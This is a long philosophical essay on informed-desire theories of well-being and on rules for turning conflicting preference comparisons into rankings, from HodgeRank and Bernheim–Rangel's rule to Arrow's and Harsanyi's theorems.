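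Defining the ideal self by full information makes it hard to distinguish learning from brainwashing. In one thought experiment, a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist discovers that it would convert her as well. She regards the book as a trap, but would call it a revelation after reading it. In another, people who try a machine that produces bliss come to regard time spent in it as the highest good. "Full information" seems to include both the book and the machine, since a person learns something about a way of living from each.

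In a stranger example, a man's informed self has a brain the size of a galaxy. This self wants to fill the world with intricate machinery, for reasons it cannot explain to the original man, and warns him that filling it with happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. The man can see what is good about puppies, but he cannot tell whether his informed self has understood something precious or has become an alien.

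One possible test is to reject any influence that could have convinced a person of anything, whatever its content. But people's love for their home town would fail this test, because they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. The novel might pass if it converts people because of its content.

Full information is the most plausible candidate for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes, because it leaves nothing about the world for a person to discover. It corrects mistakes about means, such as drinking bleach to quench a thirst, but does much less to resolve conflicts between ends. According to a view associated with David Hume, facts alone cannot determine what a person should want for its own sake. If that is right, a woman who cannot decide between loyalty and ambition may be no better able to decide once she knows all the facts.

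The theorist could instead use whatever method of reflection the person actually favours. But the person may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about what to do. It is also unclear why her wishes about her own desires should outrank the desires themselves. If she wants a rival to fail and wishes that she didn't, both attitudes are hers. This approach also implies that her favoured method could never be mistaken, yet people do reconsider a way of thinking when it leads them to conclude that they should give up something they cherish.

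Idealising a person by the method she would favour if she were idealised is circular, since we would first have to know how to idealise her. We could require only that the resulting self approve of the procedure that produced her, but successful brainwashing would also meet this condition. Adding checks leads to a regress, because each check could be extended or checked in turn. If ten copies of her spend a thousand years examining each step of her reasoning, a hundred copies could examine it for longer, and others could examine the reasoning of those copies.

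Informed selves might still agree, since perhaps most sensible procedures lead to similar values. Even if they don't, hardly any of them would lead a person to devote her life to eating bricks, so doing that now would be a mistake. Someone with few convictions arguably has nothing to lose by deferring to her informed selves, because she will learn something if they converge, and if they don't, any result is as good as another. But a person with firm convictions could lose something she cares about a great deal by following a procedure with an arbitrary outcome.

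On this argument, when the idealised selves diverge, the actual person has to decide how far to trust each of them. They can advise her but have no final authority. If she discovered that careful reflection would make her cruel, she could treat this as one more fact about herself and refuse to follow the self it would produce. She would then be partly creating her values, not just discovering them.

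This seems a sensible attitude for a person to take towards imagined advisors, but taking it means giving up the full-information account as a definition of her good. If she may reject what her informed self wants, that self's preferences do not by themselves make anything better for her. Defenders of this view also need to explain how a choice guided by no standard differs from an arbitrary one, and they have not yet worked out an explanation.

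### What happens to the global ranking

Suppose that the woman has three informed selves. Each knows everything about all three careers, but each learned about a different one first.

| Career she learned about first | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| nursing | nursing, translating, farming |
| translating | translating, nursing, farming |
| farming | translating, farming, nursing |

All three rankings are complete and transitive. But the global definition refers to *the* self who is informed about S, and here there are three. If one self's preference is enough to make an option better, nursing is both better and worse for her than translating, which is a contradiction. If all three must agree, the definition implies only that translating is better than farming.

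Making each verdict relative to one of the selves would remove the contradiction, but like relabelling the pairwise verdicts, it fails because the woman would still not know which career is better for her. Bykvist regards a similar move, for selves in different possible lives, as a last resort.

The main attraction of global idealisation was that it would produce a single ranking from a single point of view. Each of these selves has one ranking and one point of view, but the woman now has three rankings. The pairwise definition has a similar problem, because order and presentation can also affect a self who learns about just two careers. But the problem weakens the case for the pairwise definition less, because it was never meant to provide a single point of view.

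### Accepting gaps

Perhaps a theory of a person's good should not rank every pair of lives. A definition of "bald" can be acceptable even if it leaves some cases undecided. If some of the woman's informed selves prefer nursing and others prefer translating, a defender of the theory can say that the two careers are incomparable for her. Any preference that all her informed selves share still counts toward what is good for her.

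The resulting ranking has gaps but no cycles, provided that each self has transitive preferences. If every self prefers x to y and y to z, every self prefers x to z. The rule ranks none of the three lives in Bykvist's example, where the majority preferences of three possible selves ran in a circle, because the selves do not all agree on how to order any two of the lives.

How much the rule leaves unranked depends on how many selves there are and how alike they are. If ten selves each ranked two lives by tossing a coin, they would all agree only once in 512 times on average. Informed selves share a starting point and a great deal of knowledge, so they should agree far more often. Still, adding another self may break an existing agreement and can never create a new one.

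The rule therefore needs a principled limit on which selves to include. A woman who cares about her health, her friends and above all the environment might have informed selves that include a conservationist, a marine biologist and a banker who invests in green technology, but also an eco-terrorist who finds her work meaningful and loves her comrades. If the eco-terrorist counts, the selves no longer agree that blowing up power stations would be worse for this woman than studying whales. An objectivist could exclude the eco-terrorist because violence is wrong, but a theorist who derives a person's good from her desires cannot exclude her for that reason without bringing in a value that doesn't depend on those desires.

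Preferring the self most like the actual woman would often exclude the terrorist. But likeness could mean keeping as many of her desires as possible, the strongest ones or those she has held longest, and these measures may favour different selves. Rewarding closeness to her present desires is also odd, because their defects were the reason for idealising her.

Gaps are easy to accept when little depends on the choice, but harder for careers, marriages and children, where people most want guidance and their informed selves seem most likely to disagree.

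### Letting the actual person choose

Another proposal compares an informed self to a trustee, who uses her own judgment to look after someone else's interests. Suppose the actual woman could survey all her informed selves and choose one to trust. Under this proposal, she ought to do whatever that self would want her to do. She does not have to choose the self most like her, and she might feel that the eco-terrorist is what she had been looking for all along.

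One objection is that the proposal leaves the final choice to the woman whose ignorance made idealisation necessary. A defender can reply that she can no longer choose badly, because every candidate is already fully informed and coherent. Her freedom to choose also keeps her from feeling that her good is alien to her. The informed selves could vote instead, but she would then have little idea of what they had decided or why she should care, and the voting rule raises problems of its own.

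The proposal also does not let her switch between trustees whenever she likes. If she commits to the conservationist's plan and changes her mind a year later, idealisation starts from her as she is then. Her new informed selves take account of the commitment and what she would lose by abandoning it. One of them may still recommend the change, but she cannot go back to last year's list.

The reply about ignorance still leaves a serious difficulty. She cannot actually survey all her informed selves, so her choice among them is hypothetical, and someone has to specify how she makes it. She might prefer the conservationist if she met that self first, or the banker if she saw a film of each life instead of reading a summary. She might also choose differently at 25 than at 50. The proposal resolves the disagreement among her informed selves only if she would make the same choice under all these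 conditions, and the sources of that disagreement give us reason to doubt that she would.

Bykvist's objections to relying on actual preferences also apply to some versions of the proposal. If "actual" refers to whichever life a person ends up leading, then his philosopher is better off in Oxford if he goes to Oxford and better off in Sweden if he goes to Sweden. He would have to know what he would do before he could work out what he ought to do. Relying only on his present preferences would avoid this problem. But those preferences would then determine how well off he is in a life that might change his character completely, even though flexibility about such changes was supposed to be a strength of preference-based theories.

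### Doing without informed desires

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, rejects idealisation by information. He holds that a person's well-being consists in getting what she actually desires. He denies that mistaken desires, or desires a person lacks through ignorance, are a good reason to use informed desires instead, and argues that a simple theory can handle mistaken desires in a principled way.

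Murphy also notes that full-information theorists describe the informed person in different ways, and that Brandt gives her only the established facts. A simple theory doesn't have to choose between these descriptions. It also doesn't have to specify the order or medium in which she learns things, or which traits to improve, so most of the sources of disagreement disappear.

Time is still a problem, because the woman's actual desires at 25 and at 50 can conflict just as her informed desires can. Actual desires are also a poor basis for ranking lives she knows little about. She may have no preference between translating and farming, or a preference based on one holiday in the country. Heathwood's treatment of the cherry pie suggests how a simple theory can handle mistaken desires, but a good career the woman has never heard of raises the same difficulty as the untasted pineapple.

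## Turning one person's conflicting comparisons into a ranking

A person whose preferences form a cycle, or whose informed selves disagree, still needs a way to choose. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have devised rules for turning such conflicts into a ranking. The example of the woman with three possible lives is useful for testing these rules because it specifies what she would think if she knew about all three. Her pairwise selves prefer A to B by 2 points, B to C by 1 point and C to A by 3 points. The self who knows all three lives gives C 6 points, and A and B 5 each.

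### Keeping only the verdicts that never change

A cautious rule keeps a verdict only if none of the person's choices contradicts it. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed such a rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, and Fumagalli cites it in defending informed preferences. They start with a list of what a person would choose from various sets of options in different circumstances, such as times of day or shop displays. They write x P* y if she never chooses y when x is available.

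P* cannot contain a cycle, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose there were a cycle, with x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃ and so on up to xₙ P* x₁.
2. Offer the person all n options at once. She will choose at least one of them.
3. Whichever she chooses, the option just above it in the cycle is also on offer. But P* means that she never chooses it when that option is available, which is a contradiction.

The proof relies on a choice from all n options. Bernheim and Rangel assume that their list covers every finite set of options, whereas pairwise comparisons cover only sets of two. In their own example, a person chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. If we know nothing else about her, P* is cyclic. If we also know that she chooses a when all three are available, P* no longer ranks c above a, which removes the cycle.

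A theorist can apply the rule to idealised preferences by treating the choice from each set as what a self informed about that set would choose. The woman's pairwise selves choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and the self who knows all three lives chooses C. So C is above A and A is above B, but B and C are unranked, because she chooses B from the pair and C from the set of three. C is the only life with nothing above it, which matches the choice of the self who knows all three.

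This ranking has no cycle, but it is not transitive, since C is above A and A is above B while C is not above B. Giving up transitivity lets the rule withdraw just one of the three verdicts, whereas a transitive ranking would require withdrawing at least two. The rule also keeps A above B, although the self who knows all three lives is indifferent between them. Her choice of C does not show how she compares the other two.

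The rule also needs better-informed selves than pairwise idealisation provides. Choices from sets of three are not enough to rule out a cycle of four lives, W, X, Y and Z. A person could choose W from {W, X, Y}, X from {X, Y, Z}, Y from {Y, Z, W} and Z from {Z, W, X} without ever choosing a life when the one before it in the cycle was available. The same pattern can occur in a cycle of any length, so ruling out every cycle among 1,000 lives would take a self informed about all 1,000. Pairwise idealisation was meant to avoid relying on such a self. Bernheim and Rangel consider using only simple choices between two options, where people may think more clearly, but they note that cycles would then be possible again.

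Another drawback is that P* may rank very few options. Adding a choice to the list can remove a verdict but never create one. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who picks strawberry jam when only one other flavour is on sale, but buys nothing when faced with thirty flavours, so P* does not rank the jam against buying nothing. Her choices alone cannot show whether she is better off with nothing, which she chose from the full range, or with the jam, which she chose when the decision was simpler.

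They would discard choices in which a person misunderstands her options, as when American visitors to Britain look the wrong way and step into traffic. Idealisation by information does much the same in advance. They are more doubtful about following whatever a person chooses most often. We can invent as many circumstances as we like, so there is no natural way to count them, and a rare circumstance may be the one in which she thinks best. Asking her which of her choices should count does not help much either, because her answer is another choice that may conflict with the others.

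In the rule's favour, Bernheim and Rangel prove that any rule that ranks a pair that P* leaves unranked must sometimes overrule a choice, by implying that something better was available. They also show that if each circumstance brings out a self with her own complete ranking, and every self chooses from every set, then x P* y holds exactly when all the selves prefer x to y. Counting only the preferences that all of a person's informed selves share is therefore a special case of P*. Bernheim later wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer fully agreed with all his earlier positions, including some from his work with Rangel.

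### Removing the circular part

P* ignores how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, use this information in a method known as HodgeRank. The input is a margin m(x, y) for each comparison, which is positive if x wins and negative if y wins. The method gives each option a score s so as to minimise

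Σ w(x, y) [s(x) − s(y) − m(x, y)]²,

where the sum runs over the pairs compared and the weight w(x, y) can reflect how many comparisons each pair received. The differences between the scores form the consistent part of the margins, and whatever is left over is circular.

When every pair has the same weight, an option's score is its average margin against all n options, counting its margin against itself as zero. A scores (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3, B scores (−2 + 1)/3 = −1/3, and C scores (−1 + 3)/3 = 2/3. Only the differences between scores matter. Here A and B tie, and C is one point above them.

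| Comparison | Margin | Circular part | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C over A | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The three margins add up to 6 points, which is also the upper limit on what a broker could charge the woman for one cycle of the money pump. If her scores were consistent, the margins would add up to zero. HodgeRank therefore subtracts a third of the total, 2 points, from each margin.

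The result agrees exactly with the self who knows all three lives, because the pairwise selves' errors are equal in size and run the same way round the cycle, which makes them entirely circular. The self who compares A with B overlooks 2 points of craft in B, the one who compares B with C overlooks 2 points of calm in C, and the one who compares C with A overlooks 2 points of service in A.

Now suppose C offers only 1 point of calm, so its scores for calm, service and craft are 1, 0 and 4. The self who compares C with A then prefers C by only 2 points.

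| Comparison | Margin | Circular part | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5/3 | −2/3 |
| C over A | 2 | 5/3 | 1/3 |

HodgeRank puts C first, A second and B third, but the self who knows all three lives gives each of them 5 points. The errors are now 2, 1 and 2. HodgeRank subtracts their average, which leaves a remainder that looks like a real preference. With three options, the method recovers the fully informed margins only if the errors are equal around the cycle. With unequal errors, it may still get the order right if the real gaps between the options are large enough.

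Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the circular part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A natural measure is its share of the sum of the squared margins. In the original example this share is 12/14, or 86%, which indicates a very unreliable ranking even though the ranking is exactly right.

The reverse can also happen. Lives D, E, F and G, from the earlier example with travel, produced no cycle, but the self who knew all four preferred E to D by 10 to 9. HodgeRank still puts D first, with scores of 2.5 for D, 2 for E, −1.75 for F and −2.75 for G. The circular part makes up only 13% of the sum of the squared margins. If an undistorted set of scores exists, a large circular part proves that the comparisons contain large errors, but errors can also be consistent with each other, so a small circular part does not prove that the errors are small.

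The circular part can still show where a ranking is least secure. Jiang and colleagues imagine a group of gourmets who cannot agree how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer any food in the second group to any in the first. The conflicts arise between similar foods, so we can trust the broad ranking without trusting the order within each group. The same might be true of one person who is sure that she would rather work in medicine than in finance, but whose comparisons of medical careers run in a circle.

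Unlike many voting rules, HodgeRank can also handle missing comparisons. In the earlier case where no self could appreciate life both as a nurse and as a nun, suppose that informed selves prefer nursing to translating by 2 points and translating to life as a nun by 1. The method then puts nursing 3 points above life as a nun. This ranking fits both comparisons exactly, so the certificate is perfect, but only because there is no third comparison that could conflict with them. When more pairs are missing, the comparisons may be consistent within every fully compared set of three options and still form a cycle through four or more.

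The margins are hard to obtain because they come from different selves, who must all measure the strength of their preferences in the same unit. Suppose that in the original example, the self who compares C with A uses a unit half as large, and so reports a margin of 6 instead of 3. Her preference is the same, but the method now ranks B one point above A instead of equal to it.

Jiang and colleagues describe several ways to measure margins, which can also give different rankings. Using the ratios of the woman's scores instead of the differences puts A slightly above B. Recording only which life wins each comparison makes every margin equal to 1, so the whole pattern is circular and all three lives tie.

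### Asking each self about her own life

As an alternative to Dominance, Bykvist proposed comparing how much a person would favour each life while leading it. Each life then has a single value, so cycles are impossible. He calls this thinking "diagonally", because in a table of every self's attitude to every life, these values lie on the diagonal.

The rule requires the strength of each self's preferences as well as her ranking. In Bykvist's example of three selves whose preferences produce a cycle, each self ranks her own life second, so the rankings alone give no reason to put one life above another. If selves 1, 2 and 3 favoured their own lives with strengths of 6, 4 and 5, life 1 would come first, life 3 second and life 2 third. But a theorist has to explain what it means for one possible self to favour her life more strongly than another favours hers.

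Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also suggests measuring how strongly someone favours a life by how much she prefers it to something she is indifferent towards. This gives each self a zero point but doesn't give them a common unit. He points out that anyone who compares the strength of preferences across selves faces the same difficulty.

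Without a common unit, the rule can still rank a life the person would favour above one she would be neutral about, and both above one she would disfavour. That is enough to choose between a career she would love and one she would hate, but not to rank several careers she would come to like, which is probably the more common problem.

Bykvist considers adjusting the rule for regret, since a person could enjoy her life and still wish she had led another. The adjustment would subtract from each life the gap between how she rates it and how she rates the best alternative while leading it. Suppose she rates life 1 at 0 and life 2 at 20, whichever of them she leads, so that life 2 seems better. If she would rate some third life at 100 while leading life 2, and at 0 while leading life 1, the adjustment makes life 2 worth 20 − 80 = −60 and life 1 worth 0 − 20 = −20. Life 1 now ranks higher because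 of a third life that she may have no way of leading. Bykvist adds that subtracting regret would count it twice, since her attitude to her life as a whole already reflects any regret she feels in it.

A more serious worry is that a life can score well because it lowers a person's standards, or badly because it raises them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. The novel would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. Bykvist's rule may imply that she should not write the novel, simply because writing it would improve her taste. To avoid this conclusion, a theorist would have to give some weight to what she thinks now.

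### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew proposes to take a weighted average of how much a person's past, present and future selves value each option. Each self assigns every option a *utility*, a number that represents how much she values it. An option's average is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by that self's weight. If each self's weight is the same for every option, the averages form a complete and transitive ranking.

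Pettigrew's example of Aneri shows how much depends on the weights. She can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation work suits her present values, which give some importance to directing her own work. Police work would frustrate her as she is, but it would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two selves value the jobs as follows:

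| Self | Conservation | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 7 | 3 |
| Aneri as a police officer | 4 | 8 |

Bykvist's rule compares 8 with 7 and favours police work. If the present self has weight w and the other self has weight 1 − w, conservation averages 4 + 3w and police work averages 8 − 5w. Conservation has the higher average if w is more than a half, and police work does if w is less. Aneri therefore can't use the averages to choose until someone has decided how much her present values matter.

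The choice of scale can have the same effect as a choice of weight. Pettigrew compares utilities in standard decision theory to temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the preferences they represent. If we double the police officer's numbers to 8 and 16, her preferences stay the same, but conservation now wins only if w is more than two-thirds. So averaging needs a common unit, as HodgeRank and Bykvist's rule do. It doesn't need a common zero, since adding a constant to one self's utilities changes every option's average by the same amount.

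A theorist could weight each self by how long it lasts, but the durations depend on which job Aneri chooses. If she joins the police and her values change after one year of a forty-year career, her present self gets a weight of 1/40, and the average favours the police. If she takes the conservation job and her values stay the same, her present self gets all the weight, and the average favours conservation. Either job is therefore the right one if she takes it. A theorist could instead score each job using that job's own durations, which gives conservation 7 and the police about 7.9. This is very nearly Bykvist's rule again.

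Pettigrew's other cases suggest that no simple formula will do:

- Erik can pay £50 now for a £6,000 trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love it today but probably not then, so his older self's tastes seem to matter most.
- Fernando can commit himself to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that he will later prefer to leave the money to his children. It is much less obvious that his later values should prevail.
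- Deborah can conceive now, while she has a virus that would give her child a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty, or wait two weeks until the risk has gone. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange it for any other. Few people would count that future love as a reason not to wait.

A theorist could fit these judgments by choosing different weights for each case. But that choice would reflect a view about which of a person's attitudes deserve respect, such as taste in Erik's case and conviction in Fernando's. The view may be sensible, but it does not come from the averaging, so someone who wants to derive what is good for a person from her own preferences needs to explain its source.

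Bykvist objects to letting any other self influence the value of a life. Suppose a person would value life 1 at 0 and life 2 at 20, whichever of those two she led, but would value them at 50 and 5 if she led a third life. If all three selves' valuations have equal weight, life 1 averages 16.7 and life 2 averages 15, so life 1 ranks higher. Yet she would be indifferent to life 1 if she led it and would love life 2 if she led that. Ignoring the third self when comparing these two lives would avoid this result. But if the weights change from pair to pair, cycles are possible again, as they were under Dominance.

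Averaging also needs selves who can score every option, but each of the woman's pairwise selves knows only two lives. A theorist could average the scores each life receives from the two selves who know about it. This correctly ranks C first with 5 points, and A and B equal with 4 each. When C offers only 1 point of calm, C still wins with 4.5, although the self who knows all three lives is indifferent. The method favours C because both selves who know about a life count its best value, while only one of them counts each of its other values. It therefore rewards a life that is outstanding in one respect over a life that is good in several.

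### Leaving gaps or filling them

HodgeRank and averaging always produce a complete ranking, and so does Bykvist's rule when strengths of attitude are comparable. Bernheim and Rangel's rule often leaves some pairs of options unranked. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether a person's preferences could be incomplete even under ideal conditions.

The usual argument that they could be is the *small-improvement argument*, and the earlier examples of the surgeon and the cellist and of flu and migraine rely on it. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, discusses a version by the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which someone has no preference between a legal career and a philosophical one, even if the legal career pays $1,000 more. If she were indifferent between the original two, transitivity would require her to prefer the improved legal career to philosophy.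 Since she doesn't, her ranking has a gap.

Raleigh points out that the example can be used against transitivity instead of completeness. If her preferences are complete, then having no preference between law and philosophy means being indifferent between them, and transitivity fails. The example shows only that these preferences cannot be both complete and transitive. A defender of both principles could deny that a fully rational person would have such preferences, and say that she should instead be unsure which career is better. This reply is harder to apply to an informed self, who has no further facts to be unsure about.

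Money-pump arguments cannot settle whether to give up completeness or transitivity, because the ones for transitivity assume completeness. Someone with a gap in her ranking might give up the improved legal career for philosophy and then give up philosophy for the original legal career, ending with $1,000 less. But Raleigh reports Johan Gustafsson's point that gaps only permit her to make these trades, whereas a cycle is supposed to require a person to make losing trades. This makes gaps look less harmful. Raleigh thinks, without much confidence, that transitivity is more central to our ordinary idea of rational choice.

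There is a further reason to prefer gaps when a person's informed selves disagree, because a gap then records a known conflict between selves who each have a claim to speak for her. In the small-improvement argument, we have to infer the gap from her reluctance to choose. A complete ranking can hide the conflict, and can even include verdicts that none of the selves accept. When C offers only 1 point of calm, HodgeRank puts C above B, even though the self informed about B and C prefers B and the self who knows all three lives is indifferent. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves all three lives unranked here, because the self who knows them all would be willing to choose any of them.

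Gaps in the ranking are a practical problem, since the woman still has to lead some life, but she can choose one without pretending that it is better for her than the others. She can exclude any life that is worse than another on offer and pick from the rest however she likes, perhaps using HodgeRank to break ties. If she can switch later, she can avoid a series of trades that leaves her worse off by refusing any life that is worse than one she has already given up. This policy would stop the lawyer from ending up $1,000 poorer without requiring her to decide whether law or philosophy is the better career.

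## Combining the idealised preferences of many people

Suppose that idealisation has worked for every member of a group, so that each has a complete and transitive ranking of the options. The group may still have no ranking of its own. For example, three siblings have inherited a house by the sea, which they can keep for holidays, rent out or sell. Their fully informed rankings are:

| Sibling | First | Second | Third |
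|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | keep | rent out | sell |
| Ben | rent out | sell | keep |
| Chloe | sell | keep | rent out |

Ana and Chloe prefer keeping the house to renting it out, Ana and Ben prefer renting it out to selling it, and Ben and Chloe prefer selling it to keeping it. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each sibling's are transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem, the "paradox of voting", in 1785.

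### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other method would do better. He considered rules that take a ranking from each person and produce a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that such a rule might have to meet:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result whatever rankings people have.
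- **Social ordering:** the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's verdict on x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

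Arrow proved that when a group has three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

To meet the first condition, a rule for three people ranking three options must handle 2,197 combinations of rankings, because each person can rank the options in 13 ways if ties are allowed. Arrow required this because people may have to choose a rule before they know one another's preferences. His reason is especially strong for idealised preferences, because nobody knows in advance what people would want if they were better informed.

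Independence requires the rule to consider each pair of options separately. The *Borda count*, which the Chevalier de Borda proposed in Condorcet's time, violates it. With three options, the count gives 2 points to each person's first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the third. The siblings' options tie at 3 points each. Now suppose that Ana's ranking is rent, keep, sell, Ben's is sell, keep, rent, and Chloe's is rent, sell, keep. Nobody has changed their mind about keeping versus selling, but selling now scores 3 and keeping scores 2 because of where people rank renting.

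A special case shows how Arrow's conditions conflict. The argument is a simplification for this discussion and is much narrower than Arrow's proof. Suppose that a rule treats the three siblings alike and the three options alike. Independence then means that it must treat every two-to-one split in the same way. It has three choices:

1. It can follow the majority, but the siblings' rankings then produce a cycle.
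2. It can follow the minority, but this produces a cycle in the opposite direction.
3. It can declare a tie. Suppose Ana and Ben both rank the options keep, rent, sell, while Chloe ranks them sell, keep, rent. Keeping then ties with selling, and renting ties with selling, so keeping must also tie with renting. But all three siblings prefer keeping to renting, so weak Pareto requires the group to prefer it too.

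Arrow's theorem also covers rules that treat people or options unequally.

Allowing incomplete rankings avoids dictatorship only to a limited extent. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) shows that rules of Arrow's kind for such rankings are *oligarchies*, in which the group ranks x at least as high as y only when every member of some fixed set of people does. The set can include everyone, which seems fair, but the group then ranks only what everyone agrees on, and the siblings agree on nothing. The same paper reports a theorem by Pini and colleagues that if every ranking must have a best or a worst option, only dictatorships remain.

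### Whether to count pair by pair

The mathematician Saari argues in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* that independence causes the trouble because it discards the information that each voter is consistent. A rule that considers each pair separately works equally well for people who can compare two options but cannot rank three. The siblings vote two to one for keeping over renting, renting over selling, and selling over keeping. Another family could produce the same totals if two members each had this cycle as their own preferences and the third had the opposite cycle. For that family, the cycle would fairly summarise what most members think. Pairwise majority voting cannot distinguish the two families, so it gives them the same result.

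Saari would let the group's preference between x and y also depend on how many other options each person ranks between them. That number is a rough sign of how strongly the person prefers one to the other, and only someone with a ranking can supply it. Among methods that give points for positions in a ranking, only the Borda count meets this weakened condition while treating all voters alike and respecting unanimous preferences. In later work, Saari divides the information in pairwise comparisons into a part that causes no difficulties and an "error" part that causes all of them, much as HodgeRank separates consistent margins from circular ones.

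There is also quantitative evidence that independence wastes information. Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński tested its effects on synthetic and real data and found that, in several settings, knowing how people rank other options makes it easier to estimate which of x and y gives the group more welfare.

The Borda count has the drawback that its result depends on which options are listed. Suppose two people rank four options A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, C, D, A. If only A and B are available, A wins by two votes to one. With C added, the Borda count gives A and B 4 points each. With D added too, B wins by 7 points to 6, though nobody thinks C or D is better than B. The philosopher Michael Dummett defended the method by arguing that a longer list gives a less crude measure of strength of preference, so we should expect new options to affect the result. This defence is reasonable for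 an election with a fixed set of candidates, but the dependence on the list is more worrying when the options are possible lives or futures, because someone has to decide which ones to include.

The main reply to Saari is Risse's *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005). Risse accepts that Saari's objection defeats simple pairwise majority voting, but he defends another majority method, *Kemeny's rule*, which selects the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Each sibling's own ranking agrees with five of their nine pairwise votes and every other ranking agrees with four, so the siblings' three rankings tie. Kemeny's rule always selects at least one ranking, but it too violates independence.

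Risse argues that the possibility of inconsistent voters cannot favour the Borda count, because the count needs a ranking from every voter and inconsistent voters don't have one. If the voters do have rankings, we can ask for them and rule out inconsistency. He concludes that both methods are reasonable and that neither side can refute the other without assuming its own view of what combining preferences is for.

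Risse's reply seems correct for people who have rankings, but it does not help pairwise idealisation. A person's pairwise selves may supply comparisons that fit no ranking, which would make her just like the inconsistent voters Saari describes.

### When everyone has the same cycle

Now suppose the siblings' preferences come from pairwise idealisation. Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's informed selves all prefer keeping the house to renting it out, renting it out to selling it, and selling it to keeping it. Because the siblings agree about every pair, weak Pareto requires the group to have the same three preferences, which form a cycle.

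Saari uses a unanimous cycle of this kind to explain why theorists of voting assume that individuals have transitive preferences. If the preferences fed into a voting rule lack structure, there is no reason to expect structure in the result. Arrow's theorem needs five conditions to produce a contradiction, but here weak Pareto and social ordering are enough. Even a dictatorship would not avoid the contradiction, because the dictator's own preferences form the cycle. Adding up strengths of preference would not remove the cycle either. If a thousand people had the same pairwise margins as the woman with three possible lives, the totals would be 2,000, 1,000 and 3,000 points around the same cycle.

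A large group is rarely unanimous about anything, but people may well share a preference cycle if it comes from the options and how information about them affects people, rather than from one person's peculiarities. In May's experiment, all 17 students with circular preferences had the same cycle, so if their answers reflected stable preferences, a committee of them would have been unanimous.

A theorist could first turn each person's comparisons into a ranking and apply weak Pareto only to the rankings. The siblings' final ranking would then have to overrule at least one comparison on which they all agreed. This may be acceptable, since the selves who agreed that keeping is better than renting had learned nothing special about selling. But this approach can also create disagreement. If Ana reverses her preference between selling and keeping, her ranking becomes keep, rent, sell. If Ben instead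 reverses his between keeping and renting, he gets rent, sell, keep, and if Chloe reverses hers between renting and selling, she gets sell, keep, rent. These are the rankings in the first table, so a majority vote brings back the cycle that each sibling removed.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow's rules use only people's rankings of the options. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi also used their preferences between lotteries, such as a coin toss that decides whether to keep the house or sell it. A person has *expected-utility preferences* if we can assign utilities to the options so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average utility. Such preferences must be complete and transitive, among other things.

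The theorem, which *Measure of Morality* (2025) sets out formally, makes three assumptions:

1. Each person i has expected-utility preferences, with utilities uᵢ.
2. The group also has expected-utility preferences, with utilities W.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This condition is called *Pareto indifference*.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

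W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

If the group must also prefer one lottery to another whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other, all the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive.

A case with two people shows why the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Suppose option x gives them utilities of 10 and 0, y gives them 0 and 10, and z gives them 5 each. A coin toss between x and y gives each person an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and z. By Pareto indifference, the group is indifferent too, so the group's utility W(z) must be halfway between W(x) and W(y). The same reasoning applies to every lottery. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the individuals' utilities and must average across lotteries as theirs do, which a weighted sum does.

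Someone who cares about equality may reject the third assumption because they think the group should prefer option z, which is certain to treat the two people equally, to the coin toss, which is certain to leave one of them with nothing.

Pairwise idealisation can break the first assumption, because no utilities can represent a person whose preferences form a cycle, which leaves nothing to put into the sum for her. Incomplete preferences are much less of a problem. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a far more general version of the theorem that allows them, and even allows infinite populations, but still assumes that each person's preferences are transitive.

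*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) also allows incomplete preferences, by giving each person several utility functions and counting only the preferences that all of these functions share. This could represent a person whose informed selves are each consistent but disagree with one another. The group then also has several utility functions, each combining those of its members. So Harsanyi's approach can handle the disagreement between selves that causes problems for global idealisation, but not the cycles that cause problems for pairwise idealisation.

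### Comparing strength of preference between people

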